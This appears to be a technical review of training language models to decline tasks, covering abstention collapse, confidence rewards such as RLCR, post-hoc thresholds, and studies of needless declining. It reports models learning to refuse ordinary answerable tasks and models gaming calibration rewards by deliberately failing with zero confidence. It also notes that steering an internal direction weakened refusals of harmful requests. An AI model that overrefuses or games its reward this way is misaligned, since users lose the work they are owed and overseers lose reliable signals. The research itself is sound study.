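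The same outcome occurred in other experiments that didn't use a special first symbol. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and a credit *c* for a safe fallback, so attempting a task scored better on average only when the chance of success was above *c*. In one task, a small neural network could either try to solve a maze or walk down a clear passage to a safe square.

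With *c* = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. With *c* = 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 upwards, it quickly went to the safe square every time. This fits the first condition well, since the collapse appeared once the threshold exceeded the initial success rate. The collapse also kept the network from learning to solve the mazes, all of which had a solution.

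The results were similar for language models. With *c* = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to decline every math problem in its training set. With *c* = 0.5, Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to play Minesweeper so cautiously that it never hit a mine and never finished a board. A model trained without a fallback credit finished 67.4% of boards. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the collapsed model would have received more reward if it had learned to finish boards.

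Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm cancels the fading factor. With *c* = 0.4, doubling the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the average reward by only 0.001, but raises the first term of this objective by 0.42. With this objective and *c* = 0.5, the Minesweeper model finished 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6%.

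The drawback is that declining every task below the threshold no longer maximizes the new objective. If a task's *p* is fixed and below *c*, the best probability of answering is (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*). With *c* = 0.75 (λ = 3), that is 62.5% for the 0.6 tasks and 31% for the 0.2 tasks. The agent would average 15 points on the 100 tasks, better than the 0 for declining everything but well short of 40. Errors may be rarer in practice, because a sampled group with no right answers contributes nothing to the first term. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by about 3 percentage points.

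### KARL and the "abstention trap"

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the collapse in Llama 3.1 8B trained on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with the three-way reward at λ = 1. The worst case was a batch size of 64, where the model soon declined every question. At batch sizes of 128 and 256, accuracy also dropped early in training.

They blame groups that contain only wrong and declined responses. Declining always has a positive advantage in these groups, which were the most common of the groups that affect declining. This explains why training pushes the model to decline, but declining is the right response to most of the questions that produce these groups. The model gets stuck declining almost everything only if the habit spreads to questions it can answer, and the control run by Che and colleagues isolates that step.

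KARL bases the reward for declining on the whole group of eight responses. If any of them is right, a declined response loses 1 point, the same as a wrong one. If none is right, declining earns 1 point. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with only wrong and declined responses don't push the model towards declining. In the second stage, all questions use the group-based reward.

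The first stage needs the mixture. When Gao and colleagues used only the two-way reward in that stage, the model stopped declining. It never started again in the second stage, because it produced no declined responses to reinforce. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is zero when *a* is 1 as well as when it is 0.

The table gives percentages of the Natural Questions validation set, which Gao and colleagues used for testing, and scores per 100 questions.

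| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Llama, two-way reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, two-way reward | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 | −26.0 |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
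| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

Gao and colleagues prefer a different measure, on which KARL beats the three-way reward for both models. At λ = 1, KARL scores higher for Llama but lower for Qwen. It led Qwen to give 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the three-way reward did, so only 43% of the net extra answers were right. The Qwen model trained with the three-way reward scored higher even though it declined 83% of the questions, which looks far too cautious. On the three other question sets that Gao and colleagues tested, KARL scored higher at λ = 1 for both models.

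The new reward probably causes some of the extra errors. Suppose seven responses answer a question, each with probability *p* = 0.3 of being right. At least one is right 92% of the time, and when that happens, an eighth response that declines loses a point. The average reward is −0.84 for declining and −0.4 for answering, so the reward favors answering a question that the model should decline at λ = 1. KARL avoids the collapse partly by lowering the threshold.

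### Why other models did not collapse

The three-way reward worked for Wei and colleagues and for Pan and colleagues, whose trained models kept answering many questions. Che and colleagues point out that both used λ = 1, so normalization had no larger penalty to erase. The first condition may not have held either. With retrieved documents, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues started from gave more right answers than wrong ones, so answering everything may well have produced a positive average reward.

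That can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B without retrieved documents. Before training, it answered 30.6% of questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly and declined the rest, so answering everything would almost certainly have lost points. After training, it answered 24.9% correctly and 8.7% incorrectly and declined about 66%, which is a lot but not almost everything.

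While training Llama, Wei and colleagues also tracked declining separately in two kinds of response group. Declining rose in groups that had only wrong or declined responses, and fell in groups with at least one right answer. The model was learning to distinguish between questions before the shared push toward declining could make it decline them all. The analysis by Che and colleagues allows for this but doesn't predict which models will learn to do this in time.

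Their proof also leaves out the usual case, in which the same parameters control both whether the model answers and what it says. Their live experiments cover that case, but only for one model family, short factual questions and a designated first symbol. Results from Arora and colleagues and from Gao and colleagues make it likely that the collapse is more general. The evidence for its cause is narrower, because only Che and colleagues ran a control that removed the influence of the hard questions.

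### What to log

A developer who watches only the average reward could miss the collapse entirely. These quantities are more informative:

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average *p* on the training tasks, measured before training | It is below the answer threshold |
| Shares of right, wrong and declined responses | Right answers fall along with wrong ones |
| Chance of answering a fixed set of easy tasks | It falls while forced answers stay right |
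| Answer rate on tasks with *p* between 0.5 and the threshold | It settles above zero, so the penalty may have been lost |
| Share of groups in which every response declines | It rises towards 100% |
| Gradients of the reward and the drift penalty, logged separately | Both approach zero while coverage is low |

The fixed set of easy tasks gives the clearest early warning of collapse. The developer should check it at nearly every training step at first, since the models in the main experiment collapsed within ten steps. The developer can force answers less often, because their only purpose is to confirm that the model can still do the tasks.

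Groups in which every response gets the same reward are also worth counting, because the model learns nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging their share from the first step, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while learning stops. For a reward with only two values, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share as *s*^*G* + (1 − *s*)^*G*, where *s* is the probability that a response is right and *G* is the number of responses in a group. A three-way reward has one such term for each outcome. The log should record these outcomes separately, since a group of eight refusals may not be a good sign, as a group of eight right answers is.

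This warning comes late because, with groups of eight, all the responses decline in only 0.4% of groups when the model answers half the time, but in 92% when it answers 1% of the time. Some training programs, such as DAPO, discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, so the developer has to count these groups before they are discarded. Discarding them doesn't stop the collapse, because, as Che and colleagues prove, it doesn't change the average push from the reward per response sampled.

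## Training a confidence report and deciding afterwards

A developer can prevent the collapse by requiring the model to answer every task during training and to report a confidence *c* with each answer. After training, whoever deploys the model chooses a threshold *t*, and a simple program shows users only the answers with *c* above *t* and declines the other tasks.

A model with accurate confidence would answer all 100 tasks and report a confidence of 0.95, 0.6 or 0.2 with each answer. A hospital with λ = 3 would show its users 50 of the answers and a quiz website with λ = 1 would show 80, and neither would have to retrain the model. The grader gets all 100 answers, so it can count, without forced-answer runs, the 22 correct ones that the hospital leaves out.

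### Rewarding an honest report

Training has to reward the model for reporting its true chance of being right. A proper scoring rule does this by giving each probability report a score that is highest on average when the report matches the reporter's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report scores lower on average.

One such rule follows directly from the rewards for declining. Dividing the basic rule by 1 + λ gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Suppose the model reports *c*, and the program then draws *t* at random between 0 and 1 and gives the answer only if *c* is above *t*. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Giving the answer earns *y* − *t*, so the average score over all thresholds is

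∫₀ᶜ (*y* − *t*) d*t* = *yc* − *c*²/2

On a task with chance *p* of being right, this averages *pc* − *c*²/2, which is highest when *c* = *p*. On a 0.6 task, an honest report scores 0.18 on average. A report of 0.95 scores only 0.12, because the program also answers at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.95, where answering loses points on average. A report of 0.2 scores 0.10, because the program declines at thresholds where answering would have gained points on average.

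Apart from one term, this is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between report and outcome, with a minus sign here so that higher is better. Since *y*² = *y*,

−(*y* − *c*)² = 2(*yc* − *c*²/2) − *y*

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so both scores reward the same reports.

Savage, Schervish, and Gneiting and Raftery showed, in increasingly general forms, that averaging over thresholds with unequal weights gives other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, which is log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, weights each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 count most. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the basic rule, which is proper but not strictly proper, because any two reports on the same side of the threshold score the same.

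Giving no weight to thresholds that no user would choose may not improve decisions. Che and colleagues tried something similar in a simulation by making the Brier score constant for all reports below a threshold of 0.75. At a moderate drift penalty, the learned confidence stopped at 0.7499, since lowering it further would not have improved the score. The resulting decisions were never better than with the full Brier score.

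### Why the Brier score alone is unsafe

A model can raise its Brier score by reporting more honestly, but also by changing its answers. Adding 1 to keep the score positive, an honest reporter averages

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)

This score is lowest, at 0.75, when *p* is 0.5. If *p* is below 0.5, the score rises as the model becomes less accurate. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0 gets the maximum score of 1.

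Damani, Puri and colleagues saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They took a model that got 63% of questions right on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with paragraphs of background text, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated.

The remedy is to add a reward for correctness. If a right answer earns an extra α points, an honest reporter averages

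α*p* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)

The slope of this with respect to *p* is α − 1 + 2*p*. With α = 1, it is positive for every *p* above zero, so better answers always score higher. Damani and colleagues use this weight in a method they call RLCR. Their reward, *y* − (*y* − *c*)², is exactly twice the average over thresholds derived above. The Brier score was unsafe because it leaves out the *y* term, which depends on the answer but not on the report.

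Che and colleagues recommend a weight α above 1. For a given report *c*, a right answer earns α − 1 + 2*c* more than a wrong one. With α = 1 and a report of 0.05, the difference is only 0.1, so a model that has learned to report very low confidence on hard tasks gains little reward by getting better at them. With α = 2, the difference is 1.1.

No fixed weight is enough for the logarithmic score, because its penalty for an uncertain report becomes infinitely steep near *p* = 0. The table gives an honest reporter's average score under four rewards. The first row is for a deliberately wrong answer reported with confidence 0. Scores are comparable only within a column.

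| Chance of being right *p* | Brier alone | Brier, α = 1 | Brier, α = 2 | Logarithmic, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.24 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 1.96 | −0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 2.85 | 0.75 |

Under the logarithmic reward, an agent gets a higher expected reward by failing deliberately than by making an honest attempt, even on the 0.6 tasks. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also enter an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic reward the model did this almost every time and got nothing right, while with the Brier version it got 34.4% right. Whether training leads to deliberate failure depends on the tasks, since accuracy did not collapse on HotpotQA, where it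 was 59.5% with the logarithmic reward and 62.1% with the Brier version.

### RLCR

An RLCR model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question needs two paragraphs to answer. They removed one of these from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They used group-relative training without dividing by the standard deviation. They also trained a second pair of models on maths problems.

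The table compares RLCR with a two-way reward for correctness and with a separate classifier that learned to predict when the two-way model was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate them at all.

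| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Two-way reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Two-way reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other question sets | Two-way reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other question sets | Two-way reward and classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other question sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
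| Maths (models trained on maths) | Two-way reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths (models trained on maths) | Two-way reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Maths (models trained on maths) | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR removed most of the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.09, while asking the two-way model to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

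AUROC matters more than calibration error for deciding which answers to show, and RLCR's gains in AUROC are moderate. Reporting 0.621 for every HotpotQA answer would be calibrated but useless for choosing between answers, yet it would have given an average squared gap of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. With two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-8B, RLCR raised the AUROC on HotpotQA only to 0.58. On maths, the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did, but it requires running a second large model.

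Because of the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar question sets, a deployer with λ = 3 can't simply set the threshold to 0.75. It is safer to grade a few hundred answers from the intended use and set the threshold so that answers with reported confidence just above it are right 75% of the time.

### Training a report where declining had collapsed

Che and colleagues tested whether a confidence report avoids the collapse. The slope of the average Brier score is 2(*p* − *c*), which doesn't include the factor that shrinks when a model rarely answers. If a model reports a confidence of 0.01 on a task it has a 0.95 chance of completing correctly, the slope is 1.88, close to the maximum of 2.

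In their simulation at λ = 4.5, where the policy trained to decline had ended up answering nothing, a trained report let the agent answer 44.2% of tasks and earn 97% of the available points. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made it decline everything. Over three runs, coverage on the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared gap fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a gap of 0.05.

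This is good evidence that the collapse depends on letting the model decline during training, since the questions and the training method were the same. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the report. If the smaller model's accuracy and gap come from the same questions, always reporting 0.69 would have given a gap of 0.21, about as good as the trained report. Che and colleagues suggest that the way they read the confidence was the limit. They applied a simple linear formula to the model's internal state after the question.

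Because of that choice, they also didn't test confidence stated in words. A language model writes its confidence by sampling text. If it never writes "0.9" on a certain kind of task, it can't learn to from the Brier score, just as Granite couldn't learn to decline maths problems from three-way rewards alone. The RLCR experiments show that written reports can improve, but Damani and colleagues did not use a mixture known to cause collapse.

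### Training for accuracy and choosing answers later

The answers and the confidence can be trained separately. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train a model with a two-way reward, then fit a separate confidence estimator to it. They call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS).

Of the several estimators tested, the best overall was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. It has to be trained on graded answers but takes very little compute to run. Another estimator, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It needs no graded answers, but the model has to answer every question several times.

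Zhang and colleagues compared TAPS with three methods that teach the model to decline: R-Tuning, which relabels questions the model failed; TruthRL, the three-way reward of Wei and colleagues; and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for declining during training. All the methods started from the same three models and used the same three sets of factual questions. For each model that had learned to decline, they set the TAPS threshold so that TAPS answered the same share of questions as that model. The table shows the average percentage of given answers that were wrong.

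| Method that teaches declining | That method | Threshold on the original model (probe) | TAPS (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, declining earns 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, declining earns 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, declining earns −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

TAPS has a large advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO. Its advantage over TruthRL averages 1.5 percentage points, which at 50% coverage and λ = 3 is worth about 3 points per 100 questions. All of that advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, with which TAPS had fewer errors in all nine comparisons. With the other two models, TAPS had fewer errors in only eight of 18 comparisons and was slightly worse on average. TAPS seems to roughly match the three-way reward on factual questions and to do better with Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built to reason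 before answering.

At a fixed coverage, a method can reduce errors by answering better or by choosing better which questions to decline. TruthRL made fewer errors than a plain threshold because it had learned to answer more questions correctly. Its choice of questions to decline was no better. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy. With either method, the original model would have got about one in six of the declined questions right, so teaching the model to decline had not reduced these needless losses.

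Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a developer can control TruthRL's coverage by changing its rewards. When they raised the credit for declining from −0.5 to 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, though the change should make a model much more cautious. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the credit increased. Wei and colleagues had found a much stronger effect on CRAG, in the expected direction. It's unclear why the results differ, but a developer who needs a particular coverage can't rely on the credit to produce it. With TAPS, the developer only has to move the threshold. Adding a threshold to a model that already declines is less useful, because it can lower coverage but not raise it.

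Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every case, but it often made the model's own signs of uncertainty less informative, especially in Llama. The probe still worked because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. An estimator fitted to an earlier version of a model may not work on the current one.

### Does stated confidence track correctness?

Confidence is useful here only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects whether it will stand by its answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, without knowing there would be a second step. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

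Stated confidence predicted that later choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.16. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option predicted both almost equally well. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, this probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

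A gap like this could arise even if confidence tracked only correctness. If a model answers whenever its confidence is above some level, confidence will predict the choice almost perfectly, while luck still affects whether the answer is right. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted the later choice but predicted correctness no better than chance. This supports Kumaran's reading, as long as the option probabilities capture most of the model's information about its answer. They capture less in models that reason first, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

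The finding is a good reason not to trust stated confidence that nobody has trained or checked. It is a weaker objection to RLCR, which rewards the confidence report for matching whether the answer was right. It also applies at least as much to letting the model decide for itself, since stated confidence was tracking the model's choice to decline. In Kumaran's experiments that choice was only loosely related to correctness. The models declined wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

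### A direct comparison with a three-way reward

The strongest evidence against deciding afterwards comes from Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained an RLCR model on the same competition maths problems as their models with fixed error penalties. They showed the RLCR model's answer only when its confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). The table gives scores per 100 problems. The third column uses whichever of the five thresholds would have scored highest at each penalty, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

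| Error penalty λ | RLCR, threshold λ/(1 + λ) | RLCR, best of the five thresholds | Model trained at that penalty | Model trained at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 69 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| 5 | 52 | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| 10 | 17 | 23 | 35 | 25 |

The two approaches did about equally well when errors carried no penalty, and the three-way reward did better at every other penalty. The margin was largest at λ = 10, but about a third of it came from a badly placed threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 removed 38.2 right answers and 3.2 wrong ones per 100 problems. About 92% of the removed answers were right, so the model was slightly underconfident in that range, and the answers were just accurate enough to be worth giving at λ = 10. A deployer who had checked the model's confidence against graded answers would have kept them.

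Moving the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 changed almost nothing, so the model hardly ever reported a confidence between those values. A threshold can't make fine distinctions if the model reports only a few different confidence values. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the two methods would make identical decisions if the answers were the same and the confidence was perfectly calibrated. They suggest that in practice RLCR has to learn accurate confidence at every level, while a model trained at one penalty only has to learn which side of one threshold each task is on.

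Better thresholds helped RLCR, but it still did slightly worse at every nonzero penalty than even the single model trained at λ = 1. However, each method had only one training run, and the differences below λ = 10 are small enough that another run might reverse them. The problems also suited the three-way reward, because the model got 88% of them right without a penalty. That is above the answer threshold at every penalty except 10, so the main condition for collapse was absent.

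The average chance of being right can therefore help the developer choose between the methods. If it is well above the threshold and the error penalty is unlikely to change, training the model to decline is reasonable and may score slightly higher. If it is below the threshold, or if different users need different thresholds, the developer should train the model to answer everything and fit the confidence separately or with RLCR. Either way, the developer should keep some graded tasks out of training to set the threshold.

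## Finding needless declining in trained models

A trained model may still decline tasks it should have answered, and the remedy depends on why. If the model is unsure of its answers, a different threshold may be enough. But it may have learned a surface habit, such as choosing "Unknown" whenever a prompt offers it. A model that declines because it is unsure should decline more often as its chance of being right falls, and rewording the prompt should not change its behavior. If the model declines out of habit, how often it declines should change with the wording, even on tasks that are easy for it.

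### Abstention Inflation

Ling and colleagues call it Abstention Inflation when the prompt triggers declining. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems, half from the computer-generated set FLD and half from the human-written set FOLIO. In each problem, the model reads some statements and labels a conclusion true or false.

With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 60%. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

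The effect hardly depended on the word "Unknown". When "Triangular" or "Cerulean" replaced it, the share of responses that chose the extra option changed by 2.5 points on average and 6.2 at most. Ling and colleagues conclude that models have learned to imitate the look of declining. But one model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", which an unsure model might also do if it had no better way to decline. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were sure of their answers.

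The fall in accuracy is weak evidence of needless declining, because accuracy counts every declined task as a failure. With the option to decline, the models gave about 20 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but about 15 fewer wrong ones. The option lowered their score by about 5 points when each wrong answer lost 1 point, and raised it by about 24 when each lost 3.

The forced-answer run described earlier leads to the same conclusion. Accuracy on the declined questions averaged about 66%, which justifies declining at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.5. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%. In the combination with the highest accuracy, the model must have declined some questions needlessly even at a threshold of 0.75.

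GPT-5.4-nano has the lowest figure, on FLD, where it declined 69.4% of the questions. This case fits genuine uncertainty best, because the model's accuracy without the option to decline was 52.5%, about what guessing would give on true/false questions. Ling and colleagues, however, call it the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model declined more questions than it had got right without the option.

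Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had declined because they were unable to answer or because the question had no answer. The models chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. This shows that a model's explanation for declining can be wrong, but neither option covered cases in which the model could have answered.

These results have another possible explanation. FLD and FOLIO also contain problems whose correct label is "Unknown", because the statements neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. A model that misses a step in a proof may misclassify the problem as one of these. It would then be giving a wrong answer, not declining, and would naturally attribute the difficulty to the question. This would also explain why the option had so little effect on four-option questions, where "Unknown" is rarely a sensible answer.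 The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of 600 problems for which it was correct, so they were not choosing it indiscriminately.

Two further checks leave the question open. When the researchers ran the declined problems three more times, the models declined about two thirds of them all three times. This rules out random variation, but a model with stable doubts would do the same. The researchers also used a separate program to extract the conclusion from each model's written reasoning. Among the declined problems, 40.6% of the conclusions matched the correct answer and 37.4% matched the opposite one, so the reasoning doesn't show that the models had usually found the correct answer.

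The best evidence that models decline out of habit comes from easy problems and from comparisons before and after training. The models declined more often as proofs got longer, but they could still decline over 20% of problems that needed only one to three steps. Ling and colleagues also compared Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of how to respond to requests. In the two smaller models, tuning raised the rate of declining on FLD by 0.8 to 1.5 points for every point of accuracy it added. In the two larger models, the rate was almost the same before and after tuning.

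They attribute this to tuning examples that reward declining in the same way whether a question has no answer or is merely hard. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on examples that distinguish the two.

### Evidence that confidence drives declining

Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers when it could not decline, then checked which of the same questions it declined when it had the option. Its confidence predicted whether it would decline far better than the question's difficulty, its wording and subject, or how easily a search could find relevant information. Under a prompt that urged caution, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

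To test whether confidence causes declining, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, as it responded to 500 questions. They first calculated the average difference in activity between 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this difference should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions with no change, 7.0% with the largest addition and 66.5% with the largest subtraction.

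The effect is large, but its meaning is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence here as the probability of the best real option minus the probability of declining. The difference they added may therefore include a plain tendency to decline, which would change behaviour without changing how sure the model was of its answer.

The accuracy figures add to this doubt. As Gemma went from answering 33.5% of the questions to 93%, its selective accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, about 51% of the extra answers were right, so the questions it had declined were only slightly harder for it than the ones it had answered.

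Kumaran and colleagues also told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold. It declined more often as they raised the threshold, but it was much too cautious. They estimated that with a threshold of 46%, it still declined half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%. Its decisions to decline therefore depended on its confidence but were often needless under the stated rule.

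Both sets of findings can be true, because a model may decline the questions it is least sure of while the prompt determines how sure it has to be to answer. Ling and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the prompt, which can show that wording affects how often a model declines. Kumaran and colleagues mostly compared questions under one prompt, which can show that confidence affects which questions the model declines. Neither design rules out the other cause, and confidence alone left most of the variation in GPT-4o's declining unexplained.

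A better design varies both the stated threshold and whether the prompt includes a line telling the model how to decline. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) does this with open models, using the same questions throughout. The line can raise declining by itself, so an evaluator who adds it together with a threshold can't tell which one the model responded to.

Other features of a prompt can also have large effects on declining. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, the model gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often if the user insisted on a claim. The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the model may have been responding to that request rather than to the pressure. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found that models watching videos declined far more readily when a wall or tunnel hid an object than when the video stopped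 too early to show the outcome. The missing information was equally important in both cases, but only the wall or tunnel was a visible cue.

### Recent models on Arctic science

A high rate of declining does not by itself show a habit. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had one right option, three wrong ones and an option to decline. In a second version, a fourth wrong option replaced the right one.

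When the right option was present, ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the questions and Claude Fable 5.1 declined 36.1%. Wilcox and colleagues count all of these as false abstentions. The table shows results per 100 questions for five of the models in this condition. The declining rates come from Wilcox and colleagues, and the other figures are approximations calculated from their published results.

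| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 34 | 3 | 31 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 31 | 21 | 10 | −32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 45 | 19 | 26 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 56 | 38 | 17 | −59 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 58 | 42 | 15 | −69 |

About 92% of Astra's answers were right, so it has the highest score at both penalties even though it looks the most overcautious. Sonnet 5 also declined almost half the questions, but only about 59% of its answers were right, so it was much worse at choosing which questions to decline.

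Wilcox and colleagues didn't rerun the declined questions without the option to decline, so nobody knows how many Astra would have got right. At λ = 1, the declined questions would have been worth answering as a group only if Astra could get about 66% of all the questions right when forced to answer. Sol, which answered almost everything, got 58%. Astra may well be more capable than Sol, so some of its declining could still have been needless.

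When the right option was removed, models declined only 5.05 points more often on average, and Astra declined 11.1 points more often. Without the right option, Astra chose a wrong one on about 26% of the questions, compared with 3% when the right one was available. It seems to have often picked the most plausible option without recognising that all of them could be wrong. These results depend on the answer key, which language models wrote and checked without review by Arctic scientists.

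### How changing one kind of declining affects another

Reducing needless declining could also make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. Several groups have tested whether declining from uncertainty and refusing on policy grounds are separate inside models. They compare a model's internal activity on questions it should decline and on similar questions it should answer. The average difference is called a direction, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it, as Kumaran and colleagues did with a model's confidence.

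In November 2026, Lim and colleagues reported finding a direction for uncertainty in each of three models, using only harmless questions that had no proper answer. Strengthening this direction made the models reply that information was missing or that the question was mistaken. Strengthening the direction for policy refusal made them cite safety instead, so the two directions are different. But weakening the uncertainty direction made the models comply with most of the harmful requests they would normally refuse. Strengthening it also made them decline ordinary conversational prompts, so it may partly represent a general tendency to hold back.

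Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared questions that differed in a single phrase, such as the name of a real novel or an invented one. In Qwen3-4B, changing the direction for missing knowledge affected refusals of harmful requests, and changing the direction for harmful requests affected declining for missing knowledge. Changing the direction for ambiguous questions left refusals of harmful requests almost untouched. Itai et al. warn that trying to reduce excessive declining may weaken a model's safety behaviour.

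The overlap between policy refusals and declining from lack of knowledge may also be uneven. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, a classifier trained to detect policy refusals from a model's internal activity could also detect declining from lack of knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on declining from lack of knowledge detected policy refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

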